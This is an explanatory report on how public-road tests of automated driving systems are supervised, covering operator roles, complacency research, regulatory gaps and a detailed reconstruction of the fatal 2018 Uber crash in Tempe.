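# Safety oversight of automated vehicle tests on public roads and the role of test operators

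## How public-road tests are supervised

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver's help, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Many of these systems are still under development, and the companies that build them test them in traffic on public roads, usually with a person on board to catch the system's mistakes. "Test operator" is a general term for this person, whom companies variously call a safety driver, vehicle operator, mission specialist or safety monitor.

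The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, has completed two investigations of crashes in public-road tests of automated vehicles. According to its list, *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, one involved a shuttle in Las Vegas in 2017 and the other an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Two other automated-driving cases from January 2026, both involving Waymo vehicles, were still open in April 2026.

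### The system and its limits

Engineers use the term "dynamic driving task" for steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not for choosing the destination. SAE, the engineering body whose vocabulary US regulators have adopted, defines six levels of automation by how much of this task the machine performs, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, explains the levels in its crash-reporting order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Level 0 means no automation. At Level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver stays fully engaged. Systems at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems (ADS). A Level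 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances but can prompt the human to take back control at any time. A Level 4 system needs no standby human within its limits, and a Level 5 system can drive in all circumstances.

NHTSA classifies a prototype by what its developer intends it to become, so an unfinished automated driving system (ADS) counts as an ADS whether or not a person on board supervises it. From the outside, a Level 4 prototype with a person behind the wheel looks just like a Level 2 car. NHTSA acknowledges on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that some companies have reported Level 2 systems as ADS in their filings, and vice versa.

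The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of conditions, including roads, speeds and weather, for which developers design it. Uber's ODD in Tempe was typical. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it covered urban and rural roads that the company had already mapped, but not highways, and allowed driving at up to 45 mph at any hour, except in heavy rain or snow. The software let operators switch on the ADS only on the mapped roads. Operators had to monitor other conditions, including the weather, themselves.

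### Why developers test in traffic

Road testing should come late in the testing sequence. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group within SAE, advises developers in its *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) to first evaluate the ADS through subsystem tests, computer simulation and controlled track tests. SAE (2020) assumes in its guidance on road tests that the developer has by then identified the hazards, tested the measures against them and checked that any added equipment does not interfere with the base vehicle's systems.

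Public roads expose automated vehicles to hazards that nobody has thought to stage on a test track. Developers want the data recorded on these drives as much as the miles driven. NTSB investigators found that Uber kept 40 test cars and 254 vehicle operators in Tempe to test its system and collect data for improving it. Developers of software that relies on machine learning expect it to make errors while it is being developed.

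The NTSB told the Department of Transportation in 2018 that manufacturers' road tests cannot be used to demonstrate safety, and that developers need to define what makes the system safe before they take it onto the road. Road tests can still be used to find the remaining faults, as long as something other than the ADS protects the public in the meantime. In a supervised test, that protection comes mostly from the operator.

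### Supervised tests, driver assistance and driverless vehicles

Test operators and private owners of cars with Level 2 assistance, which NHTSA counts in the millions, both watch a machine steer and brake. A finished Level 2 product will always need a driver, whereas a test operator supervises a system that its developer hopes will eventually work without supervision. The test system's software changes between drives, and some of its faults are unknown. The operator also has an employer, who picks the route, sets the hours and decides what else the operator has to do while watching. The employer has far more control over the operator than a manufacturer has over a private owner, and can use it to train and check the operator or to add duties that make the watching harder.

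A Level 3 owner may wait for the car's takeover request, but a test operator cannot rely on getting one. A prototype can fail without issuing a request, because the fault may be in the part that should have detected the problem. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium therefore defines the two roles separately, calling the Level 3 owner a "fallback-ready user" and the person in the prototype a "fallback test driver".

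In driverless operation, nobody on board has a driving role. If something breaks, the ADS itself has to reach what regulators call a minimal risk condition. A 2018 order by Arizona's governor, quoted by the NTSB, defines this as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop. Without a human supervising the test, an early prototype would have to reach that state unaided, and it may not do so reliably.

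### The task, step by step

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium divides the operator's job into two functions, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one. In practice, these functions involve smaller steps, each of which takes time.

A test operator has to watch both the road and the automated system. According to the NTSB, Uber's 2018 procedures required operators to do this while holding their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, to take control in emergencies, and to log unusual events on a tablet. Logging interferes with watching the road because operators have to look away to make each entry.

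The operator must then recognise a failure. This is harder than spotting a hazard, as any driver does, because the operator must also judge how the vehicle will respond. For a second or so, a car that will brake late for a pedestrian behaves the same as one that will not brake at all. The consortium wants operators to learn the strengths and weaknesses of each type of sensor so that they know where to expect errors. It also wants them to be able to tell at any moment whether the ADS is on, since an operator who wrongly believes it is on may leave the car with nobody driving it.

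The operator must then decide whether to intervene or wait. According to the NTSB, Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified an object. This policy may appeal to a developer, who learns more by letting an error continue, but waiting uses up some of the few seconds the operator has to act.

The operator acts by taking over, which means braking, steering or using some other device to assume control. In Uber's cars, the operator could also take over by pressing the accelerator or pushing down a red knob on the centre console. A takeover is one form of disengagement, the end of automated control during a drive. The system can also disengage by itself. Uber's ADS gave an early audible alert when the car approached the edge of the mapped area, and if the operator did not respond, it sounded another and began to slow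 the car. After a sensor fault, the alert came only at the moment of disengagement. California's regulations limit the term "disengagement" to failures of the technology and takeovers that safety requires, while engineers use it whenever the automation goes off, even for a rest break. The consortium stopped using the term because of this inconsistency.

Once the operator responds, the vehicle still needs room to stop. A car travelling at speed *v* stops within a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *t* is the time before the brakes take hold and *a* is the deceleration. Police in Tempe calculated that Uber's test car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on the road where it crashed. At that rate, if the operator takes two seconds to notice, decide and move, a car needs about 96 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 206 feet from 45 mph, including 132 feet before the brakes take hold. The NTSB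 calculated that an attentive operator in the Tempe crash would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start responding. Whether that margin is enough depends heavily on the speeds and sight lines that the company chose when it planned the route. It also depends on automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less when it seldom fails, which lengthens *t* by delaying the operator's response.

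### Test operators and their controls

An operator in the driver's seat has the fullest set of controls. Under SAE's definition, which the consortium reproduces, an in-vehicle fallback test driver must be able to brake, accelerate, steer and select a gear from inside the vehicle.

The person in the passenger seat is either an assistant or the only safety monitor. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber carried an assistant called an "event tagger", who followed the vehicle's path on a laptop and annotated anything of interest while a colleague sat behind the wheel. In some robotaxis, the only safety monitor sits in the passenger seat. That person cannot reach the pedals in an ordinary car and depends on whatever stop command the company has provided. A monitor who can only stop the car does not meet SAE's definition, and cannot accelerate out of a junction or steer round a cyclist.

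Low-speed shuttles often have no steering wheel or pedals, so the attendant usually has an emergency-stop button and a hand-held controller instead. Stopping is a sensible response to most trouble at shuttle speeds, but a stopped shuttle can still be in the path of a lorry, and a hard stop can throw a passenger to the floor.

Remote operators work from outside the vehicle. Some only advise the ADS, for example by confirming that it may pass an obstruction, while others drive the vehicle over a data link. They see the road through cameras, and any delay on the link adds to *t* in the stopping formula. Standards for remote operators are less developed. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers supervision from inside the vehicle but not remote driving.

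### The layers behind the operator

No one watches perfectly for a whole shift, so a test needs other protections. The NTSB treats these protections as layers and holds that the harm from removing one depends on what the remaining layers can do.

A second person on board is the oldest of these layers of supervision. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends two people during early testing, with clearly divided duties and both free to raise concerns. The operator in the driver's seat can then concentrate on safety while the colleague handles notes and system status. The NTSB adds that the colleague's presence reminds the operator of the job. Uber moved to a single operator in September and October 2017, after a new tablet had simplified logging. It told investigators that the change allowed it to put more test vehicles on the road.

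Independent emergency braking works even if both people miss the hazard. Many production cars use radar or cameras to warn of a collision and brake automatically, and a developer who converts such a car can leave this feature on. Uber had switched it off in Tempe to avoid possible radar interference with its own sensors. By December 2018, the company had resolved the problem by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system should take priority if both commanded the brakes.

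Driver monitoring checks whether the test operator is watching the road. A camera that just records the cabin helps only if a supervisor reviews the video, and Uber supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely did. The system Uber installed after the crash sounds a chime when the operator has looked away for several seconds and reports the lapse to a supervisor. This is a much stronger safeguard because it can bring the operator's eyes back to the road during the same drive.

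Adding safety layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two operators each miss one hazard in ten. Together they miss one in a hundred if their lapses are independent, but up to one in ten if they tend to look down at the same moment, for example because the system has flagged something on their screens. Emergency braking with its own sensors doesn't depend on where the operators are looking.

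The company is responsible for maintaining these protections, which would otherwise lapse. A safety management system (SMS) is the formal arrangement for doing so. According to the NTSB, an SMS comprises safety policy, the management of known risks, continual checks on whether the controls work, and the training and communication that lead employees to take safety seriously. SAE also says test managers should explain software updates to the people in the cars, ensure that odd behaviour is reported consistently, and pair novices with experienced testers.

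### Federal and state authority

The state and federal governments provide oversight from outside the company, and the state may require a permit. Their division of responsibilities predates automation. NHTSA regulates the safety design and performance of vehicles and equipment, while the states regulate the human driver and most aspects of operation. NHTSA's *Best Practices for State Highway Safety Officials* lists driver licensing, vehicle registration and inspection, traffic control and law enforcement among the states' tasks.

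At the federal level, manufacturers certify their own vehicles' compliance with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and pursue recalls. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) notes that those standards mostly assume a human driver. A vehicle that cannot meet them needs an exemption, and federal law caps one important kind at 2,500 new vehicles per manufacturer per year, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. NHTSA said in April 2025 that it would expand its exemption programme for automated vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

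Neither federal vehicle standards nor state driver licensing covers an ADS under test. Uber's Volvo met every applicable federal standard, even with its added sensors and computers. Disabling its emergency braking did not change this, because no standard required such braking. Its operator held an ordinary driving licence, which was all that state law required of her, and Arizona did not require an application from a company that tested with a person inside. No official therefore had to assess whether the software and the operator could together avoid a pedestrian. The NTSB traced this gap to the fact that it may be unclear whether the computer, the human or both are controlling a test vehicle.

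State regulation of automated driving system tests has been uneven. In June 2019, by the NTSB's count, 21 states had no rules on such testing and 29 had some. California and Pennsylvania were among the states that reviewed applications. In 2025, the Congressional Research Service found that states' approaches still varied.

NHTSA has authority over prototypes because it classes an automated driving system (ADS), including its software, as motor vehicle equipment. For a car like Uber's, however, it uses that authority mainly after something has gone wrong. Its reporting order requires the company running the vehicle, which the order calls the "operator", to report a qualifying crash if the ADS was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company must therefore report such a crash even if the test operator took the wheel just before impact.

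## How well people supervise a system that rarely fails

The crash reports that NHTSA collects show where supervision has already failed, but not how often an operator misses a fault and avoids a crash only because the road is empty. To estimate that, researchers have to observe people supervising automation. They began doing so in aviation, well before there were safety drivers.

### Complacency in the laboratory

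In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 laboratory subjects use a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The subjects did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the subjects had to catch themselves. For some subjects, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

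After about 20 minutes, subjects whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine alternated in reliability. The constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor, so the result does not show that better automation makes people worse monitors. Predictability seems to have made subjects check less carefully, whatever the quality of the routine. A test operator who drives the same route every day with the same software also works in predictable conditions.

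When subjects had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the system's reliability varied. This is a good reason not to give test operators a tablet to fill in. It is weaker evidence that an undistracted operator will stay alert on the road, because the simulated malfunctions were frequent enough to score within a half-hour session. An operator in a fairly mature test car may wait weeks for a dangerous malfunction.

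Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They distinguish it from automation bias, which leads people to overlook something an imperfect decision aid has not flagged or to act on its wrong advice. In their view, neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. In a test car, two people who see no pedestrian on the display may both stop looking for one through the windscreen.

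### Complacency, vigilance and fatigue

Complacency concerns where operators direct their attention, and even a rested, alert operator can be complacent. A decline in vigilance means that operators detect less the longer they keep a monotonous watch, and it can affect someone who distrusts the system and is trying hard. Fatigue is a state of the person caused by short sleep, long hours or the time of day, and sometimes by having too little to do, which researchers call passive fatigue. The three overlap in practice, but a company that treats only one may leave the others unchanged, since more sleep, for example, does not make an operator trust the system less.

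A Swedish study of shuttle attendants shows how much alertness and attention can differ. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied all eight attendants at a test site in Linköping, where shuttles run at about 13 km/h on a 3.7-km route through a university campus and a suburb. The attendants had driven buses for nearly 17 years on average and had taken a four-day course from the shuttles' manufacturers.

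In May 2021 the researchers fitted the attendants with eye-tracking glasses for the first and last hours of an afternoon shift. For six places on the route, they had decided in advance where an attendant had to look, for example in every direction traffic might come from at a give-way line. The attendants failed to look left in 21% of the cases where they should have, right in 38% and behind in 58%.

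Sleepiness does not explain much of this. The attendants mostly rated themselves alert. Their ratings on a nine-point sleepiness scale rose by a little over one point per hour of driving, but did not differ significantly between the start and the end of the shift. They also distributed their glances in almost the same way in both hours, although a steady loss of attention should have made the last hour worse. Ahlström and colleagues suggest that the attendants relied too much on the shuttle, could not sustain their attention, or both. The similar glances fit overreliance better, since the shuttles had by then been running for more than a year and the attendants knew how they behaved.

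The percentages are an imperfect measure of attention because an eye tracker records where people look but not what they notice, and it misses peripheral vision. The researchers also did not have the attendants drive the route by hand, so it is unclear how many of these glances an experienced bus driver would skip in normal driving. They did not measure takeovers, but they report anecdotes from outside the recorded drives of shuttles running red lights and driving over obstacles with an attendant on board.

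The attendants looked at their phones 3% of the time overall but about 10% of the time at one bus stop, which the researchers took as a sign that the attendants chose moments when they had attention to spare. Most drivers do something similar. This works as long as the automation does not fail while the attendant is looking at the phone.

In a second study, which covered two months in 2023, Ahlström and colleagues found that the attendants had slept less than six hours before 27% of their shifts, yet rated themselves as sleepy for only about 1% of them. The researchers call their results a best case, because the employer had handpicked the attendants for health and dedication and managed their schedules well.

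### What test drivers do on the road

The most precise figures on test drivers' reactions are now more than a decade old. California makes companies report their disengagements, and Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. These covered 460,097 miles under automated control, 92% of them in Google's cars. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times. Both companies used trained test drivers, and Google told the state that its recruits had to show they could handle a rain simulator and other staged hazards.

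When the system failed, Google's drivers took control after an average of 0.83 seconds across 165 cases, and Mercedes-Benz's after an average of 0.84 seconds across 487 cases. Under California's rule, the clock started when the car alerted the driver, so these averages exclude the time it takes to notice a problem, which may be most of the delay when the system fails without an alert. The standard deviation at Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, larger than the mean. Because response times cannot be negative, this implies that some drivers took much longer than average.

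In these data, Mercedes-Benz recorded about 980 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Google about 1.1, yet their drivers responded equally fast. The time since the last alarm therefore seems to have little effect on how quickly a driver responds to the next one. Within each company, reaction times did lengthen as the miles accumulated, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust. But the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.16, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation, and software and routes may have changed over the same months.

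The reports also contain a few silent failures that drivers caught. Google listed 69 times its drivers took over for safety without a prompt from the car. Its engineers replayed these in a simulator and judged that 13 would have ended in a collision. None of the crashes that companies reported from the same period were the automated car's fault, so on that record the drivers caught all 13 such failures and missed none.

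Thirteen catches are too few to tell whether an operator misses 1% of dangerous failures or 10%. Drivers who missed one in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of catching 13 in a row (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25), and drivers who missed one in five would have about a 5% chance. A test driver did not prevent a later collision, in February 2016, when a Google car under automated control side-swiped a vehicle that the software had wrongly predicted would give way.

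Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight companies in China between March and July 2022. These drivers, too, were professionals, with an average of 6.8 years in driving jobs and several weeks to months of company training. One recalled that about half his group had failed the exams. Twenty-four said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it. Few had noticed their attention fading, and some felt it sharpen as a drive went on.

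This is nearly the opposite of what the laboratory studies would predict. Chu and colleagues point out that the drivers usually worked for no more than an hour at a time, on city streets where something was always happening, and that their own safety depended on the car. They also acknowledge that people may be reluctant to admit negligence to an interviewer, particularly in a sensitive job. Eight of the drivers said their companies punish or dismiss people for accidents. Even candid drivers are poorly placed to report what they failed to notice.

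The interviews are more informative about what the drivers thought they were supposed to do. Some companies told them to intervene as soon as anything felt wrong, while others, like Uber in Tempe, wanted them to hold back. One driver admitted to occasionally letting the car behave strangely on an empty road to see what would happen. Most said that in a real emergency they would take control even if the car might be right.

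Recent experiments have mostly concerned Level 3 driving. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers took over in nine scenarios, combining three traffic densities with three side tasks. The experimenters scored the quality of each takeover separately from its speed. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, likewise separates takeover time and time budget from takeover performance. California's figures measure only speed, so they don't show whether a driver who took the wheel in 0.8 seconds then steered correctly.

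Another experiment, *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), studied passive fatigue on a test track rather than in a simulator. Its 40 participants went on a rural drive with a conversational agent, built on a large language model, that checked in with them and tried to re-engage them with their surroundings. Such work is useful for designing Level 3 cars, but it bears less directly on test operators, who have to spot faults that the car does not alert them to.

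### Why a better system can leave a test no safer

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) treats the prototype and its supervisor as a single system. On this view, a developer who wants to claim that a road test is safe has to show that the supervisor is alert enough to respond in time and handles failures adequately, and that the failures are of a kind, and come at a rate, that a person can supervise effectively. The last requirement is easy to overlook because it makes the quality of supervision depend partly on the software.

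The core of the argument is a product:

*U* = *F* × *m*

Here *F* is the rate of dangerous ADS failures, *m* is the probability that the operator misses or mishandles one, and *U* is the rate of unmitigated failures. An unmitigated failure may not cause a crash, since there may be nobody in the way. *U* also excludes the risk that an operator causes a crash by taking over from a car that was about to respond correctly.

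Suppose a prototype fails dangerously once per 1,000 miles and its operator, kept busy, misses 1% of these failures. That makes one unmitigated failure per 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software until it fails dangerously once per 10,000 miles, and the operator, with much less to do, starts to miss 10%. There is still one unmitigated failure per 100,000 miles, so the tenfold improvement in the software has not made the test safer. The table extends the example with two later stages. All the numbers are illustrative.

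| Stage of development | Dangerous failures | Share missed | Unmitigated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Improved | 1 per 10,000 miles | 10% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Improved again | 1 per 20,000 miles | 40% | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| Nearly finished | 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 80% | 1 per 1,250,000 miles |

An improvement to the system makes the test safer only if *m* grows by a smaller factor than *F* shrinks. Between the second and third stages, failures become half as frequent but the operator misses four times as large a share of them, so the public is worse off. Because an operator cannot miss more than 100% of failures, *U* can never exceed *F*, and a sufficiently good system makes the test safe even if the operator is asleep. The danger is greatest at intermediate reliability, when failures are rare enough that the operator's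 attention lapses but still too frequent for the test to be safe without an operator.

There are several reasons to expect *m* to rise as failures become rarer. Operators may become complacent, and they get less practice at takeovers. The failures that remain after a year of debugging are also likely to be strange ones that nobody has learned to anticipate. But software that warns operators of more of its own failures could lower *m*, since the California drivers responded in under a second when the car alerted them.

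The multiplication is hard to dispute, but the evidence that *m* rises fast enough to cancel an improvement is indirect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied whether reliability stayed constant over half an hour, not its level over months. The slowing that Dixit and colleagues found was slight. Nobody has followed test operators while their software improved and counted the failures they missed. Still, the argument shows that falling disengagement rates are not a sufficient reason to relax supervision. If a company goes from two operators to one, and each independently misses one failure in ten, *m* rises tenfold, and the software has to fail one-tenth as often to keep the test as safe as it was.

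### Whether good management keeps operators reliable

Companies that test with people on board reply that these problems come from badly run supervision. Waymo says it stresses continued training for its operators, whom it calls autonomous specialists, takes measures against inattention, and assesses operators and tracks their performance. On this view, carefully chosen people who work for short periods under observation are not comparable to students at a flight simulator or motorists in a Level 3 car.

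Waymo's history gives some support to this. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reports that volunteer test drivers in Google's early self-driving car project often became distracted or showed signs of fatigue, even though the company had told them to pay attention. The instruction was not enough for these volunteers, who were not professionals. The trained Chinese safety drivers report doing far better. But nobody has compared volunteers and trained staff on the same drives, and the company observed the volunteers while the trained drivers described themselves, so the contrast may overstate the benefit of training.

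The Linköping attendants are a harder test of the companies' view because their employer had done most of what the companies recommend. It had selected healthy, committed people with long experience, sent them on the manufacturers' course and given them reasonable schedules. This seems to have dealt with fatigue, but the attendants were still often inattentive, skipping more than a third of the necessary glances to the right.

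Shorter spells at the wheel have the same limitation. A one-hour limit, like the one most of the Chinese drivers worked to, is a sensible guard against tiredness and probably against declining vigilance. But complacency appeared after about 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment, and a break will not remove trust built up over months of uneventful driving.

The evidence leaves most room for optimism about training. Parasuraman and Manzey rule out simple practice, meaning more hours of the same task, as a cure for complacency, but practice at catching failures may help. Subjects in the 1993 experiment stayed more alert when reliability kept changing, so a company might do well to expose operators regularly to staged faults, on a track or in a simulator, and tell them afterwards what they missed. This extrapolates from a desktop experiment and would need testing on real operators. The companies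 in the Chinese interviews did little training of this kind. Drivers said that after their novice period, their employers paid less attention to whether they understood the car correctly, and engineers gave only a rough idea of what each software update had changed. One driver said it took about a year to know the car properly.

Driver monitoring helps with lapses a camera can detect, such as the Tempe operator's glances away from the road. It helps less when an operator faces forwards but is thinking about something else. The Linköping attendants looked ahead at most of the points where they had to but neglected the sides and rear, so a system that checked only for eyes on the road ahead would have missed many of their omissions.

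All of these measures probably lower *m*, and some may lower it a lot, but a company that relies on them will have difficulty showing by how much. It could stage failures for its operators and count the misses, but to be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1%, it would need about 300 staged failures without a single miss. Operators who know they are being tested will also expect trouble, which they stop doing on an ordinary shift. Since each software release can change which failures occur, a miss rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

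## The fatal Uber test in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its ADS in the car, a 2017 Volvo XC90 SUV, and the system had been driving continuously for about 19 minutes. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Companies seldom know what share of failures their operators miss, or why, but the NTSB could reconstruct this miss almost moment by moment because the car had recorded how its software interpreted Herzberg and a camera had filmed Vasquez.

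### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, heading north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing the road from the left. Brick paving on the wide central median looked like a footpath, but signs there prohibited crossing, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet farther north. The road was dry and lit by street lights. This table summarizes the data the NTSB obtained from the car.

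| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification and predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle; no path predicted | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object; stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle; stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle; moving along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle; stationary | None |
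| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle; moving along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object; stationary, partly in the car's lane | ADS plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle; in the car's lane | ADS registers an emergency and withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle; in the car's lane | ADS sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel, which ends automated control |
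| 0.7 after | 37 | | Operator brakes |

The car slowed in the last two seconds because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, and it would have done so even on an empty road.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and a goal assigned to its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

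The lane widths in the NTSB's report suggest that Herzberg walked roughly 30 feet between detection and impact, at a brisk pace. A few successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software lost her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Even when a classification lasted long enough to accumulate several positions, the software predicted her path from an assigned goal, which had her travelling in the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car.

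The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Doing so consistently might have helped, because although the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, it could still predict that they would cross if it tracked them continuously as pedestrians.

Uber had reason to expect people in the road. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing between junctions. The company trained operators for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies. But its software made little allowance for the hazard, so the test depended heavily on the operator.

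### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or changing the braking rate (jerk) faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the ADS began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which would have made the cars brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

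The ADS did not alert the operator when this one-second suppression began. According to the final report, the alert came when the suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, an account of documents released before the final report, describes the alert as coming at the same time as the suppression.

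If the hazard was still there after a second, the ADS calculated whether it could avoid the collision within its braking limits. If it could, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the collision less severe. This last rule applied in Herzberg's case, and it is unclear whether even the gradual slowdown began before Vasquez touched the wheel.

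The collision was unavoidable only within the limits Uber had set. The recorded speeds imply that 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 73 feet from the collision point. It could have stopped from 43 mph in about 68 feet at the 0.92 g deceleration that police measured for this car and road, though with almost no room to spare, because brakes take a moment to reach full force.

Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the crash by itself. The ADS limited jerk to 5 m/s³, which makes for a smooth ride but meant that the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach its own maximum braking, longer than the time remaining. A rough calculation suggests that immediate braking within those limits would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph, compared with the 39 mph that the car recorded. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about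 23 mph.

### The braking system that Uber had switched off

The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when a person drove the car and shut off when the ADS was engaged. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that running them alongside the ADS risked radar interference, and that the car's brake module could not choose between two systems commanding the brakes at once.

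Volvo simulated what its equipment would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car missed her because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo also rated its pedestrian braking only for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when Herzberg entered its path. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with the same model, the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The standard equipment would therefore probably have prevented Herzberg's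 death, or at least made the impact much less severe.

Volvo's warning alone could have allowed an operator to stop in time. An operator who braked one second after it sounded would have had about 92 feet to stop and needed about 70. But about 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez had taken three seconds to take control after the ADS alerted her to a disengagement. With the same delay after Volvo's warning, she would have braked too late, and preventing the crash would have depended on the automatic braking.

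### How much time the operator had

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before. She began to steer roughly a second later. Her reaction was not slow. Google's test drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to react after an alert, and Vasquez had looked up before the alert sounded. But when she looked up, the car had about 60 feet left, which was too short to stop in even with instant full braking.

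Vasquez's last glance was typical of the trip. The NTSB found that she looked towards the same spot for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. In the final three minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the first lap.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the ADS tablet, but its log showed no interaction after she re-engaged the system 19 minutes before the crash. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. About 15 minutes before the drive, the cabin camera had filmed her taking a phone out of a backpack and placing it in the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. Investigators later found a slot there that could have held the phone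 within the driver's view.

To assess how much difference watching the road would have made, the NTSB considered two starting points. When the radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, she was 350 feet away, but the car was still coming out of a long curve, where drivers tend to keep their eyes on their own lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car reached the straight section of road, 243 feet from the point of impact, just as Herzberg entered the next lane. An attentive driver scanning the road normally would then have had her in view.

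The investigators calculated that a car braking at 0.92 g from 44 mph takes 2.1 seconds to stop, and subtracted this from the time to impact. They concluded that a driver could wait up to 3.5 seconds after the first detection, or 1.9 seconds after the curve, before braking fully and still stop in time. They rounded these figures to a range of two to four seconds.

The calculation can also be done with distance. The speed *v* is 64.5 feet per second and the deceleration *a* is 29.6 feet per second squared, so the braking distance is

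*v*²/2*a* = 64.5² / (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

Subtracting 70 feet from the distance available leaves what the car can cover before the driver brakes. Dividing that by the speed gives the time:

- From first detection: (350 − 70) / 64.5 ≈ 4.3 seconds.
- From the end of the curve: (243 − 70) / 64.5 ≈ 2.7 seconds.

Both figures are about 0.8 seconds longer than the NTSB's. The time to impact in the data is for a car that hardly slowed, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. During a full stop, it averages half its initial speed, so it travels 70 feet in the time an unbraked car would travel 141. Subtracting the whole stopping time therefore subtracts *v*/2*a*, or about 1.1 seconds, too much. The actual difference is a little smaller, mainly because the test car was already slowing for its turn and so covered less distance than it would have at a steady 44 mph.

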